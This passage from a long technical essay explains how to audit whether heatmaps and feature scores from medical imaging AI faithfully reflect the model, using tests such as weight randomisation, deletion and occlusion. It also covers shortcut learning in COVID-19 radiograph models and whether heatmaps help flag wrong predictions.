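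Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to radiographs, because a weight on a single pixel means nothing to a reader. A concept bottleneck needs many training images labelled for signs such as a visible lung edge, and labelling them takes radiologists' time. Amann and colleagues also say that traditional readable methods perform worse than neural networks for many uses. Suppose a readable pneumothorax model caught 85% of cases instead of 90%. At 22 cases per 1,000 radiographs, it would miss about one more collapsed lung in every 1,000 radiographs. The readable model could still be worth using if doctors who can read it caught enough of its other errors, but the hospital would have to measure how many they catch.

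### Why a safety claim needs a number

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Suppose the hospital's safety case accepts the 49 false flags per 1,000 radiographs from the earlier example, on the ground that the heatmap will help doctors reject most of them. The argument for a quantitative audit then has four steps:

1. The safety case counts on the heatmap to help doctors catch wrong flags.
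2. A heatmap that misdescribes the model could mislead them, and nobody can see by looking at it whether it is faithful.
3. Doctors' opinions that the heatmaps look convincing are therefore poor evidence for the claim.
4. The claim is about how often doctors catch errors, so it needs a measure of that rate, a threshold chosen in advance, and a test set of cases with known diagnoses.

The hospital might require doctors to reject at least 40 of the 49 false flags and no more than 1 of the 20 correct ones. If doctors with the heatmap reject exactly 40 false flags, and doctors who see the same flags without it reject 37, the department has met its threshold for false flags, but the heatmap accounts for only three of the rejections. *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) recommends this kind of comparison, in which the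 AI's predictions stay the same and only the explanation varies.

The test set also has to contain enough errors. Forty rejections out of 49 is 82%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. A test on flagged radiographs would leave out the two collapsed lungs that the model misses in every 1,000.

A hospital can base its safety case on validation alone and treat the heatmap as a convenience. It then doesn't have to prove that the heatmap helps doctors catch errors, but it should still check that the heatmap doesn't make them worse at rejecting false positives.

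Another objection is that faithfulness scores may measure the wrong thing. Cinà and colleagues concede that explanations have no obvious ground truth, so a precise score could be falsely reassuring. A hospital could skip faithfulness and measure only what doctors do, since even an unfaithful explanation can help them, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example showed. This objection is strong when the explanation is meant to help catch errors. But measuring what doctors do takes a reader study, which covers one version of the model and one group of doctors and is expensive to repeat after every update. Developers can rerun a faithfulness test without recruiting anyone.

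A critic can also rightly point out that an audit measures a rate across many patients and can't certify the particular heatmap a doctor is looking at. Accepting this concedes something to the supporters of validation, because using the heatmap is then justified by its tested performance, as using an unexplained model would be.

### What the explanation has to achieve

The right measure of an explanation depends on its purpose. Stan and colleagues recommend that evaluations specify the user, the task and the decision the explanation should support. The table applies this recommendation to four common purposes.

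| Purpose | What must be true | What would measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Catching an error in one patient | The explanation differs noticeably when the output is wrong, and the clinician has time to use it | The shares of wrong and right outputs that clinicians reject, with and without the explanation |
| Finding a model's shortcuts during development | The explanation is faithful and can display the kind of cue the model uses, and reviewers recognise that cue as irrelevant to the disease | The share of deliberately planted shortcuts that reviewers find without a hint, the false alarms they raise on sound models, and the change in score when someone alters only the suspected cue |
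| Justifying a decision to a patient | The reasons are true and actually figured in the decision, and the patient understands them | A comparison of the stated reasons with the record, faithfulness tests of any claim about the model, and patients' ability to restate the reasons and options |
| Teaching | The explanation is right about the disease, whether or not it is faithful to the model | Trainees' later accuracy on new cases without the software, compared with trainees who learned without the explanation |

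One heatmap can serve some of these purposes and fail at others. Suppose a model flags a pneumothorax because it detects the chest drain of a patient already under treatment, and the heatmap marks the drain. This helps the developer discover that the model is using a shortcut, but the treating doctor might wrongly reject a correct flag, and a trainee might learn to look for drains. A heatmap that marked the lung edge would be better for the trainee, but it would misdescribe the model and hide the fault from the developer.

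Explanations can also mislead patients about what would lower their risk. Amann and colleagues suggested in 2020 that an explainable tool could simulate how treatment or a change in lifestyle would alter a patient's risk. But as Stan and colleagues point out, a feature score measures a feature's contribution to the model's output, and that feature may not cause the disease or be worth changing. If a doctor says that weight raised the score, the patient may conclude that losing weight would lower the risk by the same amount. The doctor would need separate clinical evidence to make that claim. *The role of explainability in AI-supported medical decision-making* sets a modest goal for such explanations, which is to give a practical but incomplete account that helps a doctor and patient decide together.

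Some software needs no explanation for any of these purposes. Cinà and colleagues suggest that a tool for speeding up image reconstruction may not need one, while a tool that predicts complications might if the doctor has to discuss the risks with the patient. According to *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020), the drawbacks of an explanation may outweigh its benefits when a model has no significant impact or its performance has been sufficiently proven. A hospital that leaves out a heatmap because the model's performance is proven should be able to point to the trial or local test that shows this.

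### Looking for shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Early in the pandemic, researchers reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest radiographs with high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained models the same way to find out what they relied on. The models are now outdated, but the investigation is still a useful example of how explanations can help developers.

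The training data made shortcuts easy to learn. The 112,120 radiographs without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, and the 408 with it came from figures in scientific publications and other online sources. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as the lettering on the films, would predict the label perfectly.

DeGrave and colleagues first tested the models on radiographs from a hospital system in Valencia, Spain, where they lost half of their predictive performance. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first collection. The gap remained when the researchers used simpler models, and when they changed the Spanish labels so that an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

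Heatmaps then suggested what the models were using. Some highlighted the lungs, but the heatmaps also frequently highlighted arrows, image edges, the outline of the heart and the markers that label the left or right side of the body. DeGrave and colleagues also trained image-generating networks to make radiographs without COVID-19 resemble those with it, and the reverse. These networks changed the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also altered the markers and the image borders.

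To confirm the suspicion, DeGrave and colleagues swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. A marker typical of the positive collection raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and one typical of the negative collection lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. Moving the collarbone region to the top of the image also raised the predicted odds. That position reflected how the patients had been standing or lying.

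DeGrave and colleagues conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use, but their evidence supports a narrower role for it. The drop in accuracy at new hospitals revealed a problem, the heatmaps and generated images pointed to specific possible causes, and the swaps confirmed them. Their results also count against relying only on validation at new hospitals. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, and the positioning cue also carried over. A model that uses such cues can score well at a new hospital without detecting the disease.

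Heatmaps are much less help with a shortcut that nobody suspects. They show where a cue lies but not what it is, so a model that infers a patient's sex from the chest could produce a map that looks medically sensible. In Bassi and Attux's study, *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the heatmaps agreed with areas that radiologists considered important, but the difference between internal and external results revealed bias in the data. *CovidAID* (2020) presents heatmaps of positive cases as an additional check against over-fitting, in which a model learns peculiarities of its training data. A selection of such maps can't rule out a shortcut, even if they all mark the lungs. A doctor who sees one heatmap at a time is even less likely to notice a pattern, a difficulty that researchers have since studied with deliberately biased models.

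Physicians can help the search depend less on what developers already suspect. Radiologists could compare original radiographs with versions altered to reverse the model's output, describe every difference they see, and say which differences are unrelated to the disease. Developers would then change those features one at a time and record how much the model's score changes, using random changes of the same size as a control.

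## Testing whether an explanation reflects the model

Auditors can test whether an explanation is faithful by altering the image and recording how the model's score changes, much as DeGrave and colleagues did to test the side markers.

An audit of a heatmap or a set of feature scores can run in this order:

1. Randomise the model's weights and check that the explanation changes.
2. Remove parts of the input in the order the explanation ranks them, restore them in the same order, and record the score at each step.
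3. Hide one part at a time and compare the measured effects with the explanation.
4. Repeat the explanation on the same input and on slightly altered copies, and check that it stays much the same.

The first test requires access to the model's weights, so a hospital may have to ask the manufacturer to run it. The other tests only require the auditor to submit altered inputs and record the resulting scores and explanations.

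### Randomising the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced the first test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the last layer and working back to the first, and compared the heatmap with the original after each step. If the heatmap still looks the same after all the layers have been randomized, it never depended on what the network had learned.

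The maps from Grad-CAM and simple gradients changed, as they should. Those from Guided Backpropagation, which traces the score back to individual pixels and discards negative signals on the way, hardly changed, and the same was true of a hybrid of the two methods, Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM. These maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training. On a chest radiograph, such a method might trace the ribs, the heart and the emergency patient's faint line, regardless of which features the network had used.

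In a second version of the test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. If the explanation is the same for the original and new networks, it can't reflect the relationship between images and diagnoses, because shuffling removed that relationship from the new network's training data. This version also works for models without layers, such as the collections of decision trees that many developers use for patient records.

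The auditor needs to measure how much a heatmap has changed, because a change can be hard to see. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in an integrated gradients map after randomising several blocks of the network, although the ranking of the pixels, counting positive and negative values separately, no longer matched the original. A single measure can mislead too. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of medical image models, one type of map kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, but the overlap between the top tenth of patches in the two maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Cosine similarity alone would have suggested that the map failed the test by barely changing. Smooth maps with no negative values tend to have a high cosine similarity whatever they mark, so an auditor should also compare rankings and top patches.

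Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) proposed a pass mark for heatmaps in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They compared heatmaps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. For each heatmap method, they calculated the average similarity across 50 random pairs of maps from the trained model. A method passed if its heatmaps from the fully randomised model were less similar to the originals than that average. The reasoning is that erasing all of the model's training should change a heatmap at least as much as switching to another patient does. Five of the eight methods failed on pneumothorax radiographs and two failed on pneumonia radiographs. Grad-CAM passed on both.

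Guided Backpropagation also passed on both, though it had failed in 2018. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) also found that the method passed on tasks designed to remove confounding factors. A result applies to a particular combination of method, task and measure, so a manufacturer can't rely on a published pass for Grad-CAM on photographs of birds when assessing its own device.

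The test is also easy to pass for the wrong reason. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) point out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that random noise scores extremely well, because two maps of noise don't resemble each other. They prove this for SSIM, which includes the factor (2σ_AB + C)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C), where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small window, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Independent noise has an expected covariance of zero, which leaves only C in the numerator and makes the factor small.

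Binder and colleagues also argue that randomising only the later layers should leave a faithful heatmap partly unchanged. If the early layers don't respond to a plain area of the image, no later layer can, so that area should be blank in the heatmaps from before and after randomisation. In their experiments, Guided Backpropagation did poorly on randomisation tests but clearly beat simple gradients when they hid image regions and measured the effect. They advise against using randomisation tests to rank methods or rejecting a method on those tests alone.

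Recording the result after each step of a randomisation test can reveal faults that don't show in the final result. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* tested LeGrad, a heatmap method for transformers. Randomising only the last block changed the predicted class in between a third and two thirds of the images, yet the heatmaps' correlations with the originals stayed above 0.93. The heatmaps changed once the whole network was randomised, so an auditor who checked only that final step would have missed that they barely depended on the block nearest the output.

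### Removing patches in ranked order

Passing the randomisation test shows that a heatmap depends on the model, but not that it marks the places the model relies on. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion tests to check this. In deletion, the auditor removes patches of the image one at a time, starting with the one the heatmap ranks highest, and records the model's score after each removal until nothing is left. If the ranking is faithful, the score falls early. Insertion starts from an empty or heavily blurred image and restores the patches in the same order, so a faithful ranking should make the score rise early.

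The area under the resulting curve summarises it in one number. Let d₀ be the score for the intact image and dₖ the score after removing k of the K patches. *LAYER* (2025), an imaging study of low back pain, computes the area as

area = (1/K) × Σ (dₖ₋₁ + dₖ)/2, summed from k = 1 to k = K.

A smaller area is better for deletion and a larger one for insertion. *LAYER* also subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area to get a combined score.

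Suppose a model gives a radiograph a score of 0.90. Four patches, A to D, contribute 0.05, 0.05, 0.50 and 0.20, and the other 0.10 is the model's score for an empty image. One heatmap ranks the patches A, B, C, D. Another ranks them by their true effect, with C first and D second.

| Patches removed | Score, first heatmap | Score, second heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
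| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Area | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The area for the first heatmap is (0.875 + 0.825 + 0.55 + 0.20)/4, or about 0.61, and the area for the second is about 0.31. The average area over every possible order is 0.50, so the first heatmap did worse than a random ranking would on average. The audit should always include random orders, because an area of 0.31 or 0.61 is hard to interpret without that comparison.

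The same test works for feature scores. *Multimodal Machine Learning for Early Prediction of Metastasis* (2026) applied it to SHAP scores from models that predict whether a patient's cancer will spread. The researchers masked the inputs from the highest-ranked to the lowest, then in reverse, then in random order. For colon, lung and prostate cancer, the output changed faster when the highest-ranked inputs were masked first. For breast cancer, it changed at almost the same rate when the lowest-ranked inputs were masked first. The study describes all the models' explanations as at least moderately faithful, but the test doesn't support a ranking if reversing it makes almost no difference.

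### Hiding one patch at a time

Occlusion measures the effect of each patch separately, whereas a deletion area describes the ranking as a whole. The auditor hides one patch, records the change in the score, restores the patch and moves to the next. A grid of 16 by 16 patches takes 256 runs of the model. If hiding the patch over the emergency patient's faint line lowers the score from 0.82 to 0.35, that patch has an effect of 0.47, and a faithful heatmap should rank it near the top.

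Spearman's rank correlation compares the measured effects with the heatmap. It is 1 if both rank the patches in the same order, about 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Some patches count against the finding, and hiding them raises the model's score, so the auditor has to decide beforehand whether to compare the heatmap with the signed effects or only with their size. Signed effects are the fairer comparison for Grad-CAM, which leaves out negative evidence by design.

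Occlusion can miss evidence that appears in more than one place. Suppose the faint line crosses two patches, and the model needs only one of them to recognise a lung edge. Hiding either patch alone leaves the score at 0.82, so each has a measured effect of zero, although hiding both would lower the score. A heatmap that marked both patches would look wrong in this test but do well in the deletion test. If the correlation is low, the auditor should try hiding larger regions before calling the heatmap unfaithful.

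### Repeating the explanation

Grad-CAM normally gives the same heatmap every time for the same model and image. LIME and SHAP rely on random sampling, so their feature scores can change between runs. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refused loan. One run listed the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the three main reasons. A second run, with the same model and applicant, listed savings, the checking account and credit history. A doctor who saw only one of two such lists for a patient could not tell from it that another run had given different reasons.

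Hwang and colleagues reran SHAP five times per case on four datasets, including a diabetes dataset with 392 records. SHAP estimates what the model would do without a given input by replacing it with values from other people's records, and each run drew a new sample of 100 records. The top-ranked features often changed between runs, even when the model was very confident. The usual measure of stability, the straight-line distance between two sets of scores, could be small even when the top features had changed.

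A better measure for lists is the Jaccard distance between the top features, which is 1 minus the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either. Two top-three lists that share two features have four different features between them, so the distance is 1 − 2/4, or 0.5. The loan applicant's lists share no features, so their distance is 1. Using more records makes SHAP scores more stable but takes longer. Summarising the records into clusters also reduced the variation, but the scores could then be inaccurate, differing sharply from those based on the full dataset.

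An auditor can test how an explanation responds to small changes in the input by shifting the radiograph a few pixels or adding faint noise, keeping the copies whose score has hardly changed, and comparing the heatmaps. If the score changes a lot, a change in the heatmap may be appropriate. One common measure is max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation that any small change to the input produces.

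Arun and colleagues tested whether two separately trained networks of the same design produce similar heatmaps. For comparison, they used U-Nets, which are trained to outline the collapsed lung directly. On pneumothorax radiographs, two U-Nets agreed almost perfectly, with a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.976. The most repeatable heatmap method, XRAI, scored 0.643, and Grad-CAM scored below 0.5. However, two networks can learn different cues, and faithful heatmaps would then differ. The result is therefore better evidence that heatmaps may change after a software update than that they are unfaithful.

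XRAI was also one of the methods that failed the randomisation test. An explanation that ignores the model, such as the output of an edge detector, will be highly repeatable. Noise will pass the randomisation test but fail the repeatability test. An auditor who runs only one of these tests can therefore approve a useless explanation.

### How removing patches misleads

Deletion, insertion and occlusion all depend on removing part of an image, and the software has to fill the gap with something, usually black or grey. The result is unlike the images the model was trained on. Petsiuk and colleagues warned that the fill could itself look like evidence. For example, if the first region restored to a blank canvas is oval, a model may classify it as a balloon. They therefore used a blurred canvas for insertion. For deletion they used a constant colour, because models could often fill in a small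 blurred patch from its surroundings.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured the problem on everyday photographs. As they blacked out patches of an image, a standard convolutional network began to predict mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons. With a quarter of the image blacked out, most of its predictions had little to do with the photograph. Its predictions also changed quickly when they blacked out the least important patches first.

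This invalidated the test of explanations. Jain and colleagues removed the patches that LIME ranked highest for the convolutional network, then repeated the test with three other rankings: one from a second network of the same design, one from a different kind of network, and one chosen at random. All four flipped the network's predictions at about the same rate. An auditor would have concluded that the explanation was no better than chance, when the black patches themselves caused most of the flips. Training the network on images with missing patches reduced the problem, but the auditor would then be testing a different model from the one the hospital uses.

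Transformers can avoid this problem. They divide an image into patches and combine information from them in a step called attention, so the software can leave a patch out of the calculation altogether. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer kept making sensible predictions, and its own LIME explanation clearly beat the random ranking.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, checked how much this matters in medicine. They trained a transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. The dataset had 1,022 scans, each of one breast, and 116 were used for testing. They ran the deletion test on several heatmap methods with four ways of removing a patch: making it black, making it white, giving it the darkest value in that scan, or masking it from the transformer's attention. They recorded the model's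 confidence after removing each 5% of the patches. The table gives the deletion areas for four of the heatmap methods and for a random order.

| Ranking | Black | Darkest value in scan | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
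| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scored about the same as a random order. Black and white were both outside the range of values in real scans, and confidence collapsed whichever patches were masked first. With attention masking, the random order's score rose to 0.512 and all four methods beat it. Poolpol and colleagues say that fixed fills made the methods resemble random masking, but their figures support this mainly for black, since Grad-CAM scored well above random with the other two fills.

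They also stress that the ranking of methods changed with the protocol. Grad-CAM had the best insertion area (0.637, against 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout), but Gradient Attention Rollout did better over the first 30% of deletions, where lower is better (0.110 against 0.117). The confidence intervals overlap in both comparisons, so this is weak evidence that the ranking really reversed. The evidence for a gap between these two methods and the others is much stronger. *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging* (2025) also found that Grad-CAM was the most faithful method on blood cell and breast ultrasound images when paired with one type of transformer.

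Grad-CAM draws a separate map for each diagnosis, whereas a plain attention map is the same for "benign" and "malignant". Poolpol and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM with its maps averaged over the three diagnoses. Its deletion area worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 for last-layer attention. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from making its maps specific to a diagnosis. The study was limited to one dataset and one model, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. A heatmap can still be faithful to a weak model, but the methods might rank differently on a more accurate one.

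Metrics can also favour a particular shape of heatmap. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that sharp maps score better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It considers deletion the better metric because the first altered images stay close to the original. *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations* (2024) found that existing metrics overlap and can fail to show that a random map is uninformative. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* found that random masks sometimes beat established methods on one metric for brain MRI and chest radiographs. A manufacturer that reports a single favourable metric may have chosen the one that suits its heatmaps.

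### An audit of vision-language models

Some newer systems answer written questions about a radiograph, such as whether the heart is enlarged. These vision-language models often come with an attention heatmap, which marks the patches that the model drew on while producing its answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, audited several of them along three axes:

- On 637 radiographs from the PadChest dataset, they measured how far the heatmap overlapped the boxes that radiologists had drawn. As controls, they used the same boxes shifted, moved far away or replaced with boxes of random size.
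- On 643 cases from CheXlocalize, they measured how much of the heatmap lay inside radiologists' more exact outlines, with shuffled outlines as the control.
- On PadChest again, they filled each patch with grey in turn and correlated the effect on the answer with the heatmap.

Only the third axis tests faithfulness directly, since a model may base its answer on something that no radiologist would mark.

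The main model tested was MedGemma-4B, a medical model, in its original form and in versions fine-tuned to answer reworded questions consistently. Its heatmap covered the true boxes less than any of the controls did (0.037 against 0.042 to 0.052). No heatmap method for vision-language models placed more than 22% of the heatmap's total inside the outlines. The correlation with occlusion was −0.098 for the original MedGemma-4B, −0.050 and −0.168 for its two main fine-tuned versions, and −0.117 for Qwen3-VL, a general-purpose model.

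LLaVA-RAD, a radiology model, had a positive correlation of 0.137, but it hardly used the image. It gave the same answer without the radiograph 99.1% of the time, so hiding patches had almost no effect to explain. An auditor should first check whether the model's answers change without the image, because a heatmap over a radiograph is misleading if the answer came from the wording of the question.

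Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that every vision-language model failed on at least one axis, while two conventional chest radiograph classifiers, a DenseNet and a ResNet, passed on all three. The finding about the vision-language models is well supported. The negative correlations also appeared with other heatmap methods, including integrated gradients, and no fill colour produced a positive one. But the correlations are small, and on a second dataset, VinDr-CXR, they were slightly positive, at 0.053 to 0.061. It is therefore safer to describe the heatmaps as almost unrelated to what drove the answers than as pointing away from it. The audit also filled patches with grey instead of masking attention.

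There is less evidence on the classifiers. Both clearly beat the shuffled outlines, and the DenseNet passed an insertion test, with an area of 0.690 against 0.666 for a random order. The study reports no occlusion correlation for either classifier, although that is the test the other models failed most clearly. The DenseNet also placed only 20.9% of its heatmap inside the outlines, no better than MedGemma's best result. Running the occlusion test on the classifiers would show whether the test can detect a faithful heatmap.

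CheXagent, a vision-language model for chest radiographs, doesn't expose the attention needed for a heatmap. The researchers instead compared the effect of hiding the region radiologists had boxed with that of hiding a random region of the same size. The difference was large on the VinDr-CXR dataset, at 0.568, but only 0.038 on PadChest, where the confidence interval included zero. The model may therefore rely on the marked region in one dataset but not in another, so a hospital should repeat the test on its own images.

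### Training for better-placed heatmaps

Developers can also change a model's training to improve its heatmaps, which is called explanation regularisation. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested one such method in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, using 3,064 brain MRI images from 233 patients with one of three types of tumour. The method adds a penalty during training if the heatmap of a flipped or cropped image differs from the original heatmap flipped or cropped in the same way. The heatmaps moved towards the tumours, even though the method doesn't show the model where the tumours are.

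The highest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour in 36.0% of images, up from 27.2% with ordinary training. The share of the heatmap inside the tumour rose from 11.2% to 18.0%. Faithfulness didn't clearly improve. The insertion area improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but the deletion area worsened from 0.36 to 0.41. A third metric, based on removing whole regions at a time, stayed at 0.57.

These differences are small compared with the variation between the five splits of the data, and Akter and colleagues used only one random seed, so the study doesn't prove that faithfulness stayed the same. The two sets of heatmaps also came from different models, and one model may lose confidence faster than the other regardless of what the heatmap marks. The result does show that a developer can't use the better placement of heatmaps as proof that they are more faithful. Other researchers had already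 found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from parts of the image outside the tumour, so a heatmap concentrated on the tumour could hide what the model was using.

### What a pass entitles an auditor to claim

After a successful audit of the pneumothorax software, an auditor could write that the heatmap changed when the weights were randomised, that removing its top patches lowered the score faster than removing random ones, and that it stayed stable under small changes to the image. The auditor should also state the model version, the set of radiographs and how patches were removed. The auditor could not claim that the marked region contains disease, which would require checking its overlap with radiologists' marks, or that the heatmap will show when a flag is wrong. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria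 (2026) tested two networks whose Grad-CAM maps easily passed the randomisation test, with correlations of 0.030 and −0.125 between the maps before and after randomisation. The maps still didn't reliably identify wrong predictions.

Few researchers have proposed thresholds. For randomisation, Arun and colleagues' comparison with other patients' heatmaps is a sensible threshold. Their minimum SSIM of 0.5 for repeatability is only the midpoint of the scale, and nothing links it to what a doctor would notice. For SHAP, Hwang and colleagues shuffle a common ranking by varying amounts, measure how far apart the shuffled copies are on average for each amount, and use the smallest average as the threshold. They then report how many pairs of runs differ by more than the threshold, but don't say what share would be too many.

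*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a reporting checklist, recommends that developers publish at least one randomisation check, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, along with the known weaknesses of their method. It sets no pass mark for the check or the metrics. A universal pass mark for the deletion area would make little sense, because in the breast MRI study the area for patches removed in random order rose from 0.355 to 0.512 when only the way of removing them changed.

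A hospital can instead set its own threshold relative to chance. It might require the heatmap's deletion area to be smaller than the average for 100 random removal orders on at least 90% of a local set of flagged radiographs. It would choose the removal method before anyone sees the results. The hospital should count correct and false flags separately. In the earlier example, where 20 of every 69 flags were correct, a combined figure could hide whether the heatmap was faithful mainly when the model was right.

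## Testing whether an explanation reveals wrong predictions

A heatmap can warn of errors only if it tends to look different when the model is wrong. A heatmap that passes every test of faithfulness can still fail to do this, because a skin fold that the model mistakes for a lung edge gets the same red patch as a real edge.

Failure detection means identifying which individual predictions are probably wrong without knowing the true diagnosis. Even without an explanation, the hospital has the software's confidence as a clue. A flag that barely clears the threshold is more likely to be wrong than one that clears it easily. An explanation is therefore useful for failure detection only if it separates right from wrong predictions better than confidence does, or if combining the two works better than confidence alone.

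Bernhardt and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification*, compared nine confidence scores on six medical imaging datasets. None of the advanced scores consistently beat a simple softmax baseline, which is the probability the model gives to its chosen answer. They concluded that failure detection is far from solved. Good calibration doesn't solve the problem either. If every flag has a score of 0.60 and 60 in every 100 flags are correct, the scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help identify which 40 are wrong.

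The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC) for failure detection. If every correct flag is paired with every wrong flag, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the correct flag has the higher value, with ties counting as half. For example, three correct flags might have decision margins of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and two wrong flags might have margins of 0.9 and 0.3. The correct flag has the larger margin in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. An uninformative signal has an AUC of 0.5, and an AUC below 0.5 means that wrong flags tend to have the higher values.

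### Heatmaps against radiologists' marks

Earlier studies mostly tested localisation, which is how well a heatmap matches the area radiologists marked as diseased. Arun and colleagues scored eight heatmap methods on pneumothorax radiographs by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a heatmap covers the radiologists' outline and little else. As a control, they averaged the outlines from their other radiographs into one mask and used it for every patient. This mask scored 0.142. Grad-CAM did not differ significantly from it, four methods were significantly worse, and only XRAI was better, at 0.224. A U-Net trained to outline the collapsed lung scored 0.404.

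A fixed picture of where pneumothoraces usually occur therefore located them about as well as Grad-CAM did. XRAI, the best method for localisation, was among the methods that failed the weight randomisation test. On the pneumonia radiographs, two methods located the disease better when the model's weights were random than when they were trained.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten findings on radiographs from Stanford. Two radiologists outlined each finding as a reference. A separate group of radiologists then outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each. A heatmap scored a hit if its highest point fell inside the reference outline, and a radiologist scored a hit if the marked point did.

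Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% lower than the radiologists'. For lung lesions, which are often small, it was 65.9% lower. The model detected support devices such as tubes well, with an AUC of 0.969, but the heatmap peaked on the device in only 35.7% of cases. Grad-CAM did best on large findings with simple shapes. It overlapped with the reference more than the radiologists' outlines did for two findings, atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material).

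Checking whether a heatmap matches the region radiologists outlined is a poor substitute for testing whether it reveals wrong predictions. Saporta and colleagues made their main comparison only on findings that were present and that the model had detected, so it can't show what heatmaps look like when the model flags a finding that is absent. They also point out that a poor match can mean the model used the wrong region, the heatmap misrepresented a model that used the right one, or both. A good match can also mislead. In the audit by Sadanandan and Behzadan, the attention map of a fully fine-tuned MedGemma peaked inside the radiologists' outline in 42.9% of cases, compared with 37.5% for the DenseNet classifier's Grad-CAM. On another dataset, however, that attention map correlated negatively with what drove the model's answers.

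Saporta and colleagues also found that heatmaps overlapped better with the disease when the model was more confident, with a correlation of 0.285 across all findings. They suggest that heatmaps may be safer to use alongside confident positive predictions. But those predictions are already more reliable according to the model's score, so the correlation is no reason to think that the heatmap adds anything.

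### The same models at three hospitals

Chapagai and colleagues directly tested failure detection when a model moves to a new site, which is when a hospital most needs it. They trained two models, DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network) and ViT-B/16 (a transformer), on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then tested both on new NIH patients and on patients from Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

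The test set had 25,554 radiographs, each checked for up to 12 findings. Each pairing of a radiograph with a possible finding counted as one decision, for a total of 303,768 decisions per model. The researchers set the thresholds on NIH data and kept them at the other sites. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so a useful warning could have caught many errors.

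The heatmaps again located disease less well than radiologists did. On 520 findings from Stanford, the highest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline in 57.5% of cases for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

To score how plausible each explanation looked, Chapagai and colleagues used anatomical enrichment. They outlined the chest region on each radiograph with software, as a shape enclosing the lungs and heart, and calculated

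enrichment = (share of the heatmap's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers).

If 60% of the heatmap lies inside a region covering 40% of the image, the enrichment is 0.60/0.40, or 1.5. A heatmap spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the region's size makes results comparable across hospitals, because some crop their radiographs more tightly around the chest.

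For DenseNet-121, the median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 at every site for both correct and wrong flags. If plausible heatmaps accompanied correct decisions, the correct flags would have had higher enrichment. The table gives the AUC for detecting failures among flags, first using the decision margin and then using the enrichment of the Grad-CAM map. Chapagai and colleagues measured the margin before the sigmoid function, so the emergency patient's margin would be about 1.5 instead of 0.32. The last column shows how much the AUC changed when they added enrichment to a confidence-based detector.

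| Model and site | Decision margin | Enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| DenseNet-121, Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| DenseNet-121, Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |
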